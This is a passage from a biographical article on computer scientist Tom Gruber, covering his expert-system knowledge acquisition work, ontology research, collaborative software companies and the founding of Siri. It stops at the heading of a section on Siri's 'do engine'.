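# The career of Tom Gruber, computer scientist and co-founder of Siri

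## Early research on putting expert knowledge into programs, 1981 to 1994

Tom Gruber (born 1959) is an American computer scientist, best known as a co-founder of Siri, the company that created the iPhone's voice assistant. He studied psychology and computer science at Loyola University New Orleans, earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1988, and worked at Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory until 1994. He then moved into software for groups of people, helping to start Intraspect Software in 1995 and later the travel site RealTravel. He co-founded Siri in 2007 and stayed on after Apple bought it in 2010, leading its advanced development until he left in 2018. Since then he has spoken and advised on what he calls humanistic AI, which augments and collaborates with people instead of competing with or replacing them.

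### Knowledge systems and their bottleneck

When Gruber began graduate work in the early 1980s, much AI research went into knowledge systems, also called expert systems, which solve problems using facts and rules taken from human experts. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. The expertise was usually put in by a knowledge engineer, who interviewed the expert, designed the program and wrote the rules. In *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, Gruber (1989) called the difficulty of this work a fundamental obstacle to the wide use of such systems.

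Gruber's explanation was that experts do not hold their knowledge in a form that a program can run. One example came from MUM, a system that researchers at Amherst were building to plan the diagnosis of chest and abdominal pain. They asked a physician how he chose his tests, and he told them to do the cheap, quick tests first and to protect the patient against a dangerous disease. A medical student could work with that advice, but a program needs somebody to specify which tests count as cheap, when to suspect a dangerous disease, and what to do when the quick test is not the informative one. The physician could also go through real cases step by step, but a record of one case leaves out his reasons for the order of the tests and cannot be applied to a patient who lacks one of the results.

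Gruber called this kind of expertise strategic knowledge, meaning knowledge used to decide what to do next rather than knowledge of what is true. Other researchers had made some progress in getting facts and classifications from experts, but programmers still mostly supplied the strategy. In MYCIN, much of it was encoded in the order of conditions within rules and in carefully tuned numbers, where physicians would not have found it.

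Gruber had already met a small version of the problem in his master's project, a communication aid for people who cannot speak. *The Speakeasy Communication Prosthesis System* (Gruber, 1984) describes a program that presents choices to a disabled user, takes a single simple response, and works out from the context what the user means to express. *Knowledge-Based Communication Prosthesis*, a much later account on his website, dates the project's start to 1981. According to that account, SpeakEasy ran on Apple IIe computers, offered words and sentences to complete what a user had begun with one button, and sent the result to a speech synthesizer. The account likens this to the predictive keyboards on phones, though SpeakEasy's suggestions came from a simple grammar and a store of people and topics, not from statistics over large amounts of text. Families and caregivers could add to that store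 without knowing how to program, and the website calls this part Gruber's first knowledge acquisition tool.

### ASK

Gruber's dissertation, which Academic Press published in 1989 as *The acquisition of strategic knowledge*, addressed the harder case of strategy. It presents a program called ASK, based on the premise that an expert who cannot state a general strategy can usually explain why a particular choice was wrong. ASK therefore works alongside a running knowledge system, and the expert interrupts when the system makes a poor recommendation.

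For the demonstration Gruber used a rebuilt version of MUM. It kept the medical knowledge of the original, but rules of three types replaced the strategy that engineers had written as program code. The system applies them in order whenever it has to decide what to do next:

- Propose rules, which Gruber also called focus rules, put forward possible actions. One of them proposes general questions, such as the patient's age and sex, when the system has no diagnosis under consideration.
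- Filter rules remove actions that violate a constraint. The simplest removes anything the system has already done.
- Select rules pick the most desirable of the actions that remain. One prefers cheap questions whose answers might bring a new diagnosis into consideration.

The user chooses one of the recommended actions and enters the result, and the cycle starts again. When two rules of the same type apply, a more specific rule can suppress a more general one.

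In the example dialogue in Gruber's 1989 article, the system has finished with the patient's history and physical examination and has no easy questions left. It offers seven tests and trial treatments as equally good. When the expert objects, ASK prompts the expert to say what kind of mistake this was, then to name one action the system should have recommended and one it should not have. The expert names an EKG, which records the heart's electrical activity, as the better choice, and an upper GI series, a set of X-rays of the digestive tract, as the worse.

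ASK then checks how the existing rules handled the two actions. A propose rule had proposed both, and no rule had chosen between them, so ASK needs a select rule that matches the EKG but not the X-rays. The expert sets the rule's conditions by clicking on the relevant facts in ASK's display of the two actions and the current diagnoses. The expert first picks the EKG's low cost and then wants to add its speed, but the system has no entry for how long a test takes. ASK lets the expert create one, "time required", by pointing to cost as a similar property and filling in a table of values for the tests.

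The resulting rule selects an action if the current goal is to gather evidence, the action could provide evidence about a diagnosis under consideration, its cost is low or less, and it takes a few minutes. ASK has already generalized from the example by replacing the EKG with a variable that can stand for any action, and by widening "low" to "low or less" because another rule treated cost that way. It has no such precedent for time, so it asks the expert whether the EKG would still be the right choice if it took no time at all, or if it took longer. Based on the answers, ASK extends the limit to a few hours. It then prints the finished rule in English, shows that the rule reduces the seven recommendations to one, the EKG, and asks for approval.

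In a second session, the expert adds an exception. If the patient may have a critical condition, the expert wants a test that could settle the question, in this case a stress test. The new rule explicitly ignores cost and takes precedence over the older one.

### What the trials found

The trials were small. Gruber himself used ASK to re-create MUM's original strategy from scratch. The physician who had served as MUM's expert then used ASK to extend an existing general strategy, and taught a colleague to use the tool.

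The colleague's first attempt went wrong. He wanted the system to finish one class of questions before starting another, as a doctor might complete the history and examination before ordering tests. He told ASK not to select the second class, meaning "not yet", but ASK built a filter rule, which banned that class permanently. A select rule would have expressed the preference he intended. The error stayed hidden until the system used up the first class and had nothing left to suggest.

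Gruber did not blame this on a careless user. ASK looks like a program that accepts explanations, but to avoid the problem the physician would have had to know how filter rules differ from select rules, and how his answers led to one or the other. Gruber conceded that in this respect ASK could widen the gap between expert and program more than a plain rule editor, which shows its rules openly. The article leaves the detailed results to the book and gives no error rates or comparison with hand-written rules. On that evidence, physicians could use ASK when an engineer had done the preparatory work and they understood how the system would apply their advice.

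The main conclusion of *The acquisition of strategic knowledge* is that a designer can trade expressive power for ease of acquisition. Each rule in ASK is limited to a flat list of conditions that leads to one of three effects, so an expert's list of reasons converts almost directly into a rule, and simple generalization methods work on it. Ordinary program code could express many more strategies, but an expert could not have assembled it by clicking on facts.

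Gruber acknowledged that ASK had considerable limitations. It chooses actions one at a time, so it does not suit problems like MYCIN's choice of a combination of drugs, where the value of each drug depends on the others. It also handles plans with goals and subgoals awkwardly. When Gruber tried to reproduce the strategy of NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, he found it possible in principle, but defining the properties that the rules needed took an engineer's skill. An expert could add easy properties like "time required" alone, but others called for programming, which ASK was meant to make less necessary. Because ASK learns from single examples and keeps no library of past cases, an expert who forgets to mention the circumstances of a choice gets a rule that applies too widely.

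Experts may not know why they do what they do. Gruber cited psychological research in which people explained their decisions with plausible theories instead of the real causes. He argued that ASK needs only a sound justification of the action, of the sort a good teacher can give, rather than a true report of the expert's thinking. That seems right for tests with known costs and yields. It helps less where the skill lies in noticing something the expert cannot name, since ASK can only use properties that somebody has defined.

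Gruber soon applied the method to engineering. In *Interactive Acquisition of Justifications* (1991), he used it for design rationale, the reasons behind a design. He described the technique as turning "why" questions into "what" questions, because people answer by choosing relevant facts from those offered.

### Ontologies at Stanford

By then Gruber was at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. With ASK, he had worked on getting knowledge into one program. He now studied how programs built by different groups in different languages could use each other's knowledge, so that each group didn't have to start from scratch. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was funding a joint effort on this problem.

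In *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), Gruber proposed that programs containing expert knowledge share a vocabulary with agreed definitions. He called this vocabulary an ontology, borrowing philosophy's term for the study of what exists, and defined it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization".

A conceptualization, in the paper, is a simplified view of some part of the world, made up of the things someone presumes to exist there and the relations among them. A scheduling program's view may include only events, resources and durations. Every knowledge system has such a view, but often only implicitly, in the habits of its programmers. "Explicit" means that somebody has written the view down. "Specification" means that the written version fixes how programs may use the terms when they exchange statements, while leaving each program free to store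 its knowledge in its own way. Gruber compared it to the type declarations in a software library, which specify what kind of data a routine accepts without revealing how the routine works. The definitions combine ordinary English, for people, with logical axioms that constrain what programs may assert.

One of the paper's examples, from the description of engineered devices, defines the relation CONNECTS. In logical notation:

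∀x,y: connects(x,y) ⇒ ¬subpart-of(x,y) ∧ ¬subpart-of(y,x) ∧ component(x) ∧ component(y)

If x connects to y, then both are components and neither is part of the other. If a program describes a wheel as part of a car and also states that the wheel connects to the car, it contradicts the definition, and another program can detect the contradiction automatically. The arrow in the definition runs only one way, so two separate components need not be connected. With a two-way arrow (⇔), which Gruber's notation also allows, any two components would count as connected if neither was part of the other, even a lamp and a kettle in different rooms.

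The paper's larger subject is Ontolingua, a system for writing such definitions once and translating them into the languages that different laboratories already used. The definitions were written in the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a notation for logic by Michael Genesereth and Richard Fikes. Gruber's main example, for a shared bibliography, defines an author as a person who has exactly one name and at least one document, and whose name as an author is the same as their name as a person, which rules out pen names. The paper gives the definition in three other languages: Epikit, a form of logic; Loom, which describes concepts by their parents and properties; and KEE, which stores objects as frames with slots to fill in.

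| Condition | Epikit | Loom | KEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author is a person | An "if author, then person" axiom | "Person" as parent concept | "Person" as superclass |
| Exactly one name | One axiom that a name exists, another that any two names are equal | A restriction to a single name | Minimum 1, maximum 1 |
| At least one document | An axiom that a document exists | "At least 1" | Minimum 1 |
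| Author's name is the person's name | An axiom of equivalence | "Same as" | No way to declare it; needs a procedure |

The KEE version was an illustration, since nobody had yet written that translator. Languages differ in what they can express, and a condition that takes one phrase in Loom needs a piece of program code in KEE. Ontolingua handled these differences roughly as a compiler does. People can write the same condition in many equivalent ways, so the system first recognized the common ones and rewrote each in a single standard form, using a fixed vocabulary that Gruber called the Frame Ontology. A separate translator for each target language then had to handle only the standard forms. When Ontolingua could not translate a sentence, it notified the user and continued.

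Gruber claimed less for shared ontologies than their later reputation might suggest. A program that commits to one guarantees consistency, but not complete answers. If one database lists Marvin Minsky as an author and a second returns no books by him, the second is still consistent with the ontology, because it may lack the records. The ontology defines every author as having at least one document, so it still makes sense to query a third database. The paper did not address how groups of people come to agree on a conceptualization, and Ontolingua did not help users decide which concepts to define. Gruber called the usefulness of common ontologies "a hypothesis" that joint studies had yet to test.

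### The dispute over the definition

The short definition spread quickly, and Gruber calls it "fabled" in his note on the paper. The Italian researcher Nicola Guarino and his colleagues objected to it because of the word "conceptualization", which Gruber had taken from a 1987 textbook by Genesereth and Nils Nilsson.

Guarino and Giaretta (1995), in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*, returned to the textbook's own example of five blocks in two piles on a table. There a conceptualization consists of the five blocks, a to e, and some relations, each of which is just the set of blocks for which it holds. "Resting on the table" is the set {c, e}. If c is moved on top of d, that set changes, and so, by the textbook's definition, does the whole conceptualization, even though nobody's idea of what it is to rest on a table has changed. The textbook had defined one state of the world, but an ontology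 should specify the meaning that stays the same from one state to the next.

To fix this, Guarino and Giaretta defined a relation across all possible situations. If W is the set of these situations and D the set of objects, a relation among n objects becomes a function W → 2^(Dⁿ), which gives, for each situation, the groups of n objects for which the relation holds. Moving a block then changes the situation but not the function. But a finite list of axioms seldom determines a single function. For example, an axiom can rule out a block resting on itself, but many different functions will still satisfy it. Guarino and Giaretta therefore wanted to weaken Gruber's wording and call an ontology a partial account of a conceptualization.

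Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, pointed out that two systems can use the same words, and even have overlapping ontologies, while the meanings their designers intended have nothing in common. Joining the systems by matching up their separate ontologies may then fail, so he thought it better for them to agree first on a single ontology of very general concepts.

The objection is sound as a point about the borrowed formalism, and it partly applies to Gruber's paper, since KIF also treats relations as sets. It applies less to what he built, because the CONNECTS axiom holds for all components in any arrangement, as Guarino thought an ontology should. Guarino and Giaretta also wanted to preserve the definition's "original (good) intuitions", but they warned that axioms always capture less than their writers mean, which is not apparent from Gruber's phrase. In *What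 is an ontology*, Guarino, Oberle and Staab (2009) still started from the phrase, as an early and informal definition, and stressed that the specification should be shared.

Gruber restated the definition in the *Encyclopedia of Database Systems*, whose first edition appeared in 2009. In the 2018 edition, he defines an ontology as a set of "representational primitives" for modeling a domain (Gruber, 2018). These are typically classes, attributes and relationships, and their definitions include information about their meaning and constraints on using them consistently. The core sentence describes what an ontology contains and leaves out the word "conceptualization", which avoids the argument about what exactly an ontology specifies.

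### The Semantic Web

Much of this work contributed to the Semantic Web, the effort from around 2001 to publish data on the web in forms that programs can interpret. Gruber was one of many contributors to this groundwork. He was fourth of the seven authors on "Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing", the 1991 paper that set out the DARPA effort's plan. *Ontologies/Knowledge Sharing*, a page on his website, calls the paper a manifesto and says the layers it described survived "somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web's formalisms. In the DARPA effort, Genesereth and Fikes wrote KIF, another group worked on a language for messages between programs, and Karl Mueller redesigned and implemented the version of Ontolingua in Gruber's 1993 paper.

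The idea was also older than the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* counts the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s as arguably the first to use computational ontologies, and lists the Cyc project, a vast collection of common-sense knowledge, as a forerunner. It treats Gruber's phrase as one popular description of an ontology, and notes that people have since applied the word to plain glossaries that contain no logic.

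Citation counts for the 1993 paper vary widely between indexes. Scinapse, an academic search engine, listed 8,311 citations in April 2026, in an entry that gives the author's name as Tobias Gruber. CiNii, a Japanese index, listed 41 in May 2025. According to Gruber's website, the paper is the most cited in the history of *Knowledge Acquisition*, the journal that published it, and of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, which absorbed that journal.

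## Software for shared knowledge, from Hypermail to RealTravel

ASK and Ontolingua both required people to state their knowledge in a form that a program could process. From 1993 Gruber also built software that required much less effort from its users. It collected what groups were already writing, in emails, project documents and eventually travel journals, and helped other people find the parts they needed. The early programs did not reason with this text, because a human reader would interpret it. In *Every ontology is a treaty*, an interview for a bulletin on the Semantic Web, Gruber (2004) explained that the software of his company Intraspect was based on the assumption that it was more valuable to get evidence of human knowledge into a collective memory than to add structure to material already online.

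### Hypermail

Hypermail turns a mailing list's archive into web pages. Each message gets its own page and address, so anyone can link to it. The program uses the emails' headers and text to identify which message each reply answers, and adds links so readers can follow the conversation.

Gruber wrote the first version in Lisp, a programming language then common in AI research. *Hypermail*, a page on his website, dates this to 1994, but the program was running by autumn 1993. On 25 October 1993, Glicksman (1993) announced a Hypermail archive of the www-talk mailing list in *New WWW service for the www-talk mail archive*. The archive covered the list's whole history and added new messages every night. Tim Berners-Lee, Marc Andreessen and other early developers of the Web were using www-talk to discuss how the Web should work, and newcomers could now read those discussions. Glicksman worked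 for Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT), the internet company that paid for Hypermail.

At first, users had to sign and send in a license agreement, although noncommercial use was free. In *info on availability of hypermail*, yandros (1993) forwarded Gruber's notice to colleagues at MIT and wished for a "better, free version". Kevin Hughes, who worked with Gruber at EIT, soon provided one. By Gruber's account, Hughes persuaded the company to give the program away without restrictions and rewrote it in C, a more widely used language. In *ANNOUNCE*, Hughes (1994) released this version on 30 July 1994, with source code that anyone could download.

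Gruber attributes Hypermail's spread to its free release. *What is Hypermail?*, an older page on his site, says he did no work on the program after its first version. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web, adopted Hypermail for its own mailing lists. W3C staff describe switching to anything else as "quite disruptive" in *Modern Mailing List Archives*.

Gruber took from Hypermail a general method for creating what he calls collective memory. People do work that already produces text, a program organizes the text in a way that preserves its context, and a search tool lets outsiders learn from it. With Hypermail, the work was email discussion, threads preserved the context, and the first web search engines served as the search tool.

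### Intraspect

Intraspect applied the same approach to companies, where most office documents at the time sat on individual PCs and most discussion took place in private email. Gruber described a prototype at a W3C workshop in September 1995. His abstract for the talk, *Collaborating around Shared Content on the WWW* (Gruber, 1995), called it a "group memory" that would track how a team found and used information as well as store the information itself. He founded Intraspect the same year with Peter Friedland and Craig Wier, and became its chief technology officer.

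The product stored documents, web pages and emails, but only those that someone had used. According to Gruber (1998), in *The Intraspect Knowledge Management Solution*, it recorded who had collected each item, when and for what task, and what colleagues had said about it. Nicholls (1998) reported in *Intraspect Software Upgrades Knowledge Server* that version 2.0 came out in October 1998 at prices from $25,000.

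KMWorld's independent review, *Intraspect Knowledge Server 2.0*, describes how people used the software. They could drag a file or web address into a folder, or email it there, since every folder had its own email address. A form recorded the author and date automatically and prompted the user for a title and description. People could browse the folders, search the text and descriptions of items, and see each item's history. Users with permission could create their own folders instead of waiting for an administrator.

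In the 2004 interview Gruber attributed much of the product's success to context. When someone on a project emails a client about requirements, Intraspect can reliably label the message with the project and client names because the workspace is already linked to both. The email's text stays unstructured, but a colleague can later restrict a search to that client without anyone having classified the message by hand.

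Gruber says that the memory grew as a by-product of people's work. KMWorld's reviewer was more cautious, writing that the product's value "largely hinges on people", who had to make contributing a routine part of their jobs. Otherwise, the reviewer warned, the folders could become unwieldy. The company's later development suggests that this was a real difficulty. By 2002, users could search the system and check documents in and out without leaving their email, in a version that Intraspect (2002) offered from $650 per user.

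The next year, in the talk *Helping organizations collaborate, communicate, and learn*, Gruber (2003) listed marketing or deploying the product as a generic tool among the things that did not work. Customers needed workspaces fitted to a particular business process, such as managing a large account, and individual users needed to benefit from it themselves. His slides ended with "If they use it, it will build itself", which does not explain how to get people to use it. In the slides, he also credited the product with helping a chemicals research firm avoid three redundant projects in a year and bring new employees up to speed 25% faster, but did not explain how anyone had measured this.

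InformationWeek's *Collaboration Apps Draw $33M To Intraspect* (2001) reported 450 customers, including Boeing, J.P. Morgan Chase and the advertising firm Ogilvy & Mather. The number of users is less clear. Gruber's figures range from "many thousands" to the "hundreds of thousands" in *Collaborative Knowledge Management*, his website's history of the company. With 450 customers, 200,000 users would mean about 440 at each, which is plausible for large companies, but there seems to be no independent count.

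GE Equity and the venture arm of the publisher Reed Elsevier led Intraspect's fifth funding round, which raised $33 million in late 2001. Investors in another round included J.P. Morgan, the advertising group WPP and KPMG, according to InternetNews' *Intraspect Software Raises $26 Million*. On 16 September 2003, the software company Vignette announced that it would buy Intraspect (*Vignette to Acquire Collaboration Leader Intraspect Software, Inc*, 2003). The price was $20 million, half in cash and half in about 4.2 million Vignette shares, according to CMSWire's *Vignette to Acquire Collaboration Leader Intraspect*. Vignette completed the purchase that December, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Vignette to offer more robust enterprise content management software* later noted.

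Vignette therefore paid about a third of what investors had put in during those two rounds alone. Gruber blames the collapse of the technology market in 2001. He says it came when Intraspect was about to go public and destroyed demand for new business software. That is probably much of the reason, though his own list of what did not work suggests that the product was also hard to sell. He became chief architect for Vignette's collaboration and portal products and had left by the 2004 interview.

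### RealTravel

His next company, RealTravel, took the same approach to the public. Travelers used its website to keep journals of their trips, with photographs, itineraries and advice, and other people used it to plan their own. Gruber was a co-founder, chief technology officer and vice president of engineering, according to *Technology and products designed by Tom Gruber* on his website. Ken Leeder, another founder, was chief executive.

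Travel writing is hard for a program to sort because place names are ambiguous. There are Parises in Texas and Ohio as well as in France, and many destinations, such as Lake Tahoe, are not towns. RealTravel dealt with this while the traveler was writing, using a technique that Gruber (2007) calls "snap to grid" in *Collective Knowledge Systems*. The name comes from the feature of drawing programs that aligns a shape with the nearest grid point. The site first asked which country the traveler had visited. It then suggested places in that country as the traveler typed, and showed the chosen one on a map. If the place was missing, the traveler could add it by saying what kind of place it was, what it was near and which state or country it belonged to.

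Every journal entry was then linked to a known location. The site could collect the best entries about California from journals that mentioned only San Francisco or San Diego, and identify where people had taken their photographs. It could also show someone interested in the temples of Angkor Wat that Siem Reap was the nearby city to stay in.

The site's other main output was personal recommendations. Sergei Lopatin built the engine, which processed the journals, their tags and their authors' profiles, and grouped similar material into clusters. Someone planning a trip entered a region, length of stay, age and family status, then rated interests the engine had selected as relevant, such as adventure or meeting people. The engine compared these answers with the clusters and the journal writers, and returned a ranked list of destinations and the journals most worth reading. The exact algorithms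 were proprietary.

Gruber has said that RealTravel had an audience of over a million people a month. UpTake, a travel research company, bought RealTravel in November 2010 and planned to run it as an independent site. Groupon, the discount site, bought UpTake on 28 February 2012, according to Xconomy's *Groupon Acquires UpTake for Undisclosed Sum* (2012). Groupon planned to close RealTravel in mid-March but keep UpTake's own website open for the time being, according to PhocusWire's *Groupon acquires Uptake in a move to double down in data*.

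### Collected and collective intelligence

In the 2007 paper, Gruber used RealTravel to illustrate what he called collective knowledge systems, in which computers gather large amounts of knowledge from people and make it more useful. He listed three basic properties of these systems: most of the content comes from people taking part in a social process, people and machines together provide information that neither could provide alone, and the system becomes more useful as more people contribute.

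His simplest example needed no new software. People post questions about faulty products on internet forums, volunteers answer them, and somebody who later types the same error message into Google finds the answer. Gruber called this combination "an amazingly competent expert system", though nobody had designed it as one. It avoided the bottleneck he had studied in the 1980s, because the experts wrote for other people and no knowledge engineer had to translate their knowledge.

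Gruber's fourth property of collective intelligence was emergent knowledge. The system had to do more than find existing answers; it had to compute answers or discoveries that were not in any of the contributions. By this standard, he thought YouTube and the photo-sharing site Flickr had only "collected intelligence". They gathered contributions and showed which were popular, but popular contributions are not necessarily true.

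A RealTravel page that listed the best journals about Thailand only sorted what people had written, while the site's recommendation engine found groupings that no traveler had described and matched them to a stranger's interests. The distinction is not sharp, however. Gruber classed TripAdvisor's average hotel ratings as "collected," yet no single reviewer supplied the average either. The difference seems to be how much a system works out from its data.

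In a footnote, Gruber argued that a system shows collective intelligence only if it is at least as competent as the individuals in it. Testing RealTravel by that standard would mean comparing its suggestions with those of a well-traveled friend or a travel agent, but the paper offers only his own experience. He told the engine that he liked wildlife, diving and nature, and it suggested the Galápagos Islands, followed by two places he had already visited. He wrote that the anecdote "is not an evaluation" and disclosed his position at the company.

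The paper's larger argument was that such systems should combine the Social Web, meaning sites built from users' contributions, with the structured data of the Semantic Web. RealTravel is weak evidence for the value of adding structured data, since Gruber acknowledged that its designers had found no need for semantic search or most other Semantic Web techniques. The site could direct a fan of the singer Jim Morrison to his grave in Paris without a formal statement that he is buried there, because a journal that mentioned him and had the right location was enough. Gruber thought that standard ontologies for people, places and tags might still have made the site quicker to build and easier to connect to other sites.

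### Tags and ontologies

Tags are words that users freely attach to a photograph or web page, and all the users' tags on a site together are called a folksonomy. In 2005 the writer Clay Shirky argued in a widely read blog post that "ontology is overrated". In his view, centrally controlled hierarchies of categories, such as the Dewey Decimal System in libraries, force things into places where they do not fit, while tags let everyone label things in their own way.

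In *Ontology of Folksonomy*, Gruber (2005) agreed with Shirky about both hierarchies and tags but objected that Shirky had confused ontologies with one narrow kind of classification. An ontology in Gruber's sense specifies what terms mean so that programs can exchange data, and it need not be a hierarchy or come from a central authority. In the 2004 interview he had called every ontology "a treaty", a social agreement among people with a common motive for sharing. His website later described that interview as predicting that top-down standards would fail, which is more than he said.

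Gruber proposed an ontology of tagging itself, so that sites could combine their tags. It would leave people free to choose their words and define only what it means to tag something. He built the definition up to a relation with five parts:

Tagging(object, tag, tagger, source, + or −)

The object might be a photograph, and the tag "beach". A program needs the tagger's identity to find people with similar interests, or to distinguish one person's opinion from a crowd's. The source identifies the site, because two sites may have different users, tags or objects. The plus or minus lets people vote against a label, for instance when a spammer has attached a popular tag to an advertisement. Each tagger gets one vote, so repeating a tag has no effect. If a site has no negative votes, other programs can treat all of its tags as positive.

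Sites also differ over whether "San Francisco" and "sanfrancisco" are the same tag. Gruber wanted each site to state its own rule, rather than all follow one, so that a program combining their data could allow for the differences.

This answers Shirky on the meaning of "ontology" but leaves his practical point largely unanswered. A shared format can show that two people on different sites both used the tag "art", but not whether they meant the same thing by it. RealTravel partly dealt with this by steering people toward one concept as they typed "art", "arts" or "art museum", a mild form of the central control that Shirky disliked. Sites would also need a reason to cooperate, and Gruber conceded in 2007 that they were unlikely to publish structured data without a business motive.

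Gruber continued to argue that folksonomies and ontologies belonged together. At a conference in 2007, a reporter was surprised to find that he liked folksonomies, according to Route Fifty's *You got your folksonomy in my ontology!* (2007). Gruber told the reporter that there were four ways to label material, each suited to different needs. From loosest to strictest, they were free tags, a fixed list of terms, a taxonomy that places specific terms under general ones, and an ontology with many kinds of relationship. This fits awkwardly with his earlier article, which compared folksonomies and ontologies to apples and oranges and rejected the idea that they were opposite ends of a spectrum. A working group called TagCommons took up the tagging ontology, but Gruber still described it as "work in progress" when the article appeared in a journal in 2007.

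## Siri as a start-up and at Apple, 2007 to 2018

After RealTravel, which recommended places to go, Gruber co-founded Siri to build software that could also carry out requests, such as booking a table at a restaurant. In *Siri*, a conference keynote, Gruber (2009) called such software a virtual personal assistant. It takes requests in conversation, learns about its user, acts on the user's behalf and improves with time. Much of the technology, and one of the other two founders, came from SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California.

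### Origins at SRI

In 2003 DARPA, the agency behind the knowledge-sharing effort of the 1990s, chose SRI to lead a project on an assistant that could learn. SRI named it CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. Bill Mark, who led the project, said in Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that DARPA wanted to help military commanders and their staff manage information, but asked for an office assistant because everyone on the large team knew how offices worked. He also said that the assistant had to learn because of the "enormous burden" of putting all the necessary knowledge into it. Gruber had worked on the same difficulty in the 1980s.

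SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* gives the 2003 award for CALO as $22 million. A January 2013 HuffPost history of Siri puts the Defense Department's total spending on the project at $150 million over five years, with about 500 people involved. If a colleague canceled shortly before a meeting, CALO could use what it had learned about each person's role to decide whether the meeting should go ahead. If not, it could find a new time, send invitations and reserve a room. It was still too unreliable for ordinary offices.

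Separately, Mark and his colleague Norman Winarsky were studying why phone companies earned so little from mobile data services. They concluded that the services were too hard to use. Their project, Vanguard, produced a phone assistant that could do less than CALO but was more practical.

Adam Cheyer worked on both projects. As CALO's chief architect, he assembled the work of 27 teams into one assistant. In Masters of Scale's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, he traces Siri to a program he built with colleagues in 1993, which took a request and passed parts of it to services on different computers. Dag Kittlaus, a manager at Motorola, tried to persuade the company to adopt Vanguard's assistant. When that failed, he joined SRI in 2007 as an entrepreneur in residence, which made him a candidate to run a new company. Winarsky told Xconomy that the idea only really began to take shape once Kittlaus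 arrived and built a live demonstration.

Kittlaus, Cheyer and several SRI colleagues worked out the plan at a weekend retreat in Half Moon Bay. HuffPost does not list Gruber among those present. He joined after SRI's commercialization board approved the venture, when Kittlaus and Cheyer wanted to complete the founding team. Kittlaus became chief executive and Cheyer vice president of engineering. Gruber was both chief technology officer and vice president of design because he thought a new way of using computers needed advances in both technology and design, according to *Intelligent UI*, a page on his website. The assistant's dry humor was mainly the work of Kittlaus and the designer Harry Saddler.

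Sources date Siri's founding to 2007 or 2008 because they refer to different events. Gruber told Business Age, in *Siri creator Tom Gruber on the future of humanistic AI*, that the founders decided in late 2007 to start the company. The company probably dates from early 2008. Gruber's website says it started in 2008, and another page there describes it as a few months old that May. Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri* gives February 2008 but says Siri "went public" then, which cannot mean a stock market listing.

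The first funding round, of $8.5 million, closed in October 2008, and a second, of $15.5 million, followed in November 2009. Menlo Ventures and Morgenthaler Ventures led both, according to Xconomy. HuffPost dates the first round to early 2008, but Xconomy's article is more specific and was written closer to the events. A 1980 law allowed SRI to license software from its government-funded research to the start-up in return for equity. Winarsky said the license covered only a small part of what CALO had produced.

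### How the app handled a request

Gruber's website uses the example of a person who asks Siri to book a good Italian restaurant near work. The phone recorded the request and sent the audio to a server, where speech recognition software turned it into text. The Siri team did not develop this software, although Gruber says they knew how to train and deploy it. They had planned to launch with typing only, until they found that speech recognition from companies such as Vlingo and Nuance, itself an SRI spinoff, had become good enough. Winarsky recalled an estimate that a service lost half its remaining users with every click, so a spoken request was a large advantage on a small screen.

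Siri next had to work out what the words meant. It started from the things people were likely to ask about, whereas many language programs of the time began by identifying the parts of speech in a sentence. Siri modelled a restaurant as something with a cuisine, address, price range and rating, so it could look for words that fitted those properties. The model also helped when the speech recognition failed. In HuffPost's example, the software might transcribe "closest coffee shop" as "closest call Felicia" in a noisy room. "Closest" usually describes a place, and people often ask an assistant about places to eat, so Siri could still guess that the user wanted coffee.

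The framework behind this was called Active Ontologies. Cheyer developed it with Didier Guzzoni, then his doctoral student and later Siri's chief scientist. Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer (2007), in *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies*, explained it with an assistant that schedules meetings. The developer draws a tree of concepts. A meeting is at the top, and below it are the things that a meeting has: people, a topic, a place and a date. Each concept also contains rules that run when new information arrives:

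- Concepts at the ends of the branches examine the user's words and rate what they might mean. The topic concept, for example, has a rule that if one word is "about", the next is probably the topic. The date concept turns "tomorrow morning" into a calendar date.
- Gathering concepts combine the results from the branches below them. The meeting concept puts the people, topic, place and date together into one command.
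- Selection concepts choose the most highly rated alternative. An assistant that could also arrange trips would use one to decide whether the user wanted a meeting or a trip.

The developer also marks which details are required. If the user says "schedule a meeting with john doe" and a place is required, the assistant asks for one. Because each concept stores the input it has received, the user can answer with a fragment such as "tomorrow morning in room 302". In a restaurant version of the tree, "Italian" would go to the cuisine concept and "near work" to the location concept, which would need the user's work address.

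Once the request was complete, Siri had to decide which services to call. Guzzoni and colleagues describe a broker, a part of the program that keeps a list of what each service can do. It can call several services at once and combine their answers, which suits a search for reviews, or try them one at a time until one succeeds, which suits a booking because it should happen only once. At a conference in 2010, Gruber asked the app for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office. The answer combined information from eight services, including Yelp for reviews, Google Maps for location and OpenTable for reservations. The app showed results on the screen so that the user could compare restaurants and see details. Cheyer recalls that a user could book a table for 7:00 and then say "make it 8:00".

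These descriptions come from the founders and from demonstrations, and they do not include how often ordinary requests succeeded. The 2007 paper describes the framework as it was before the company existed, so the finished app may have differed in details.

### Two kinds of ontology

Unlike the ontologies in Gruber's 1993 paper, which defined shared terms, an Active Ontology carries out actions. Guzzoni and colleagues call a conventional ontology a data structure and an Active Ontology "an execution environment". An Active Ontology's concepts contain the rules for interpreting a sentence, asking a question or calling a service.

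An Active Ontology also requires less agreement between groups. Siri's developers could write their own model of a restaurant and connect it to Yelp or OpenTable through the interfaces those companies already offered to outside programmers. The two companies did not have to agree on what a restaurant was. This approach was less ambitious than the Semantic Web, but it did not depend on websites agreeing to publish structured data.

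Gruber and Cheyer presented the app as an application of ontologies in a February 2010 talk titled "Siri: An Ontology-driven Application for the Masses" (Ontolog Forum, *Ontolog Invited Speaker Presentation*, 2010). But *Active*, a 2006 paper, had introduced Active Ontologies, the framework Siri used, before Gruber joined the founders. He did not originate the framework, though his earlier research may have influenced how the team used it.

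### The "do engine"

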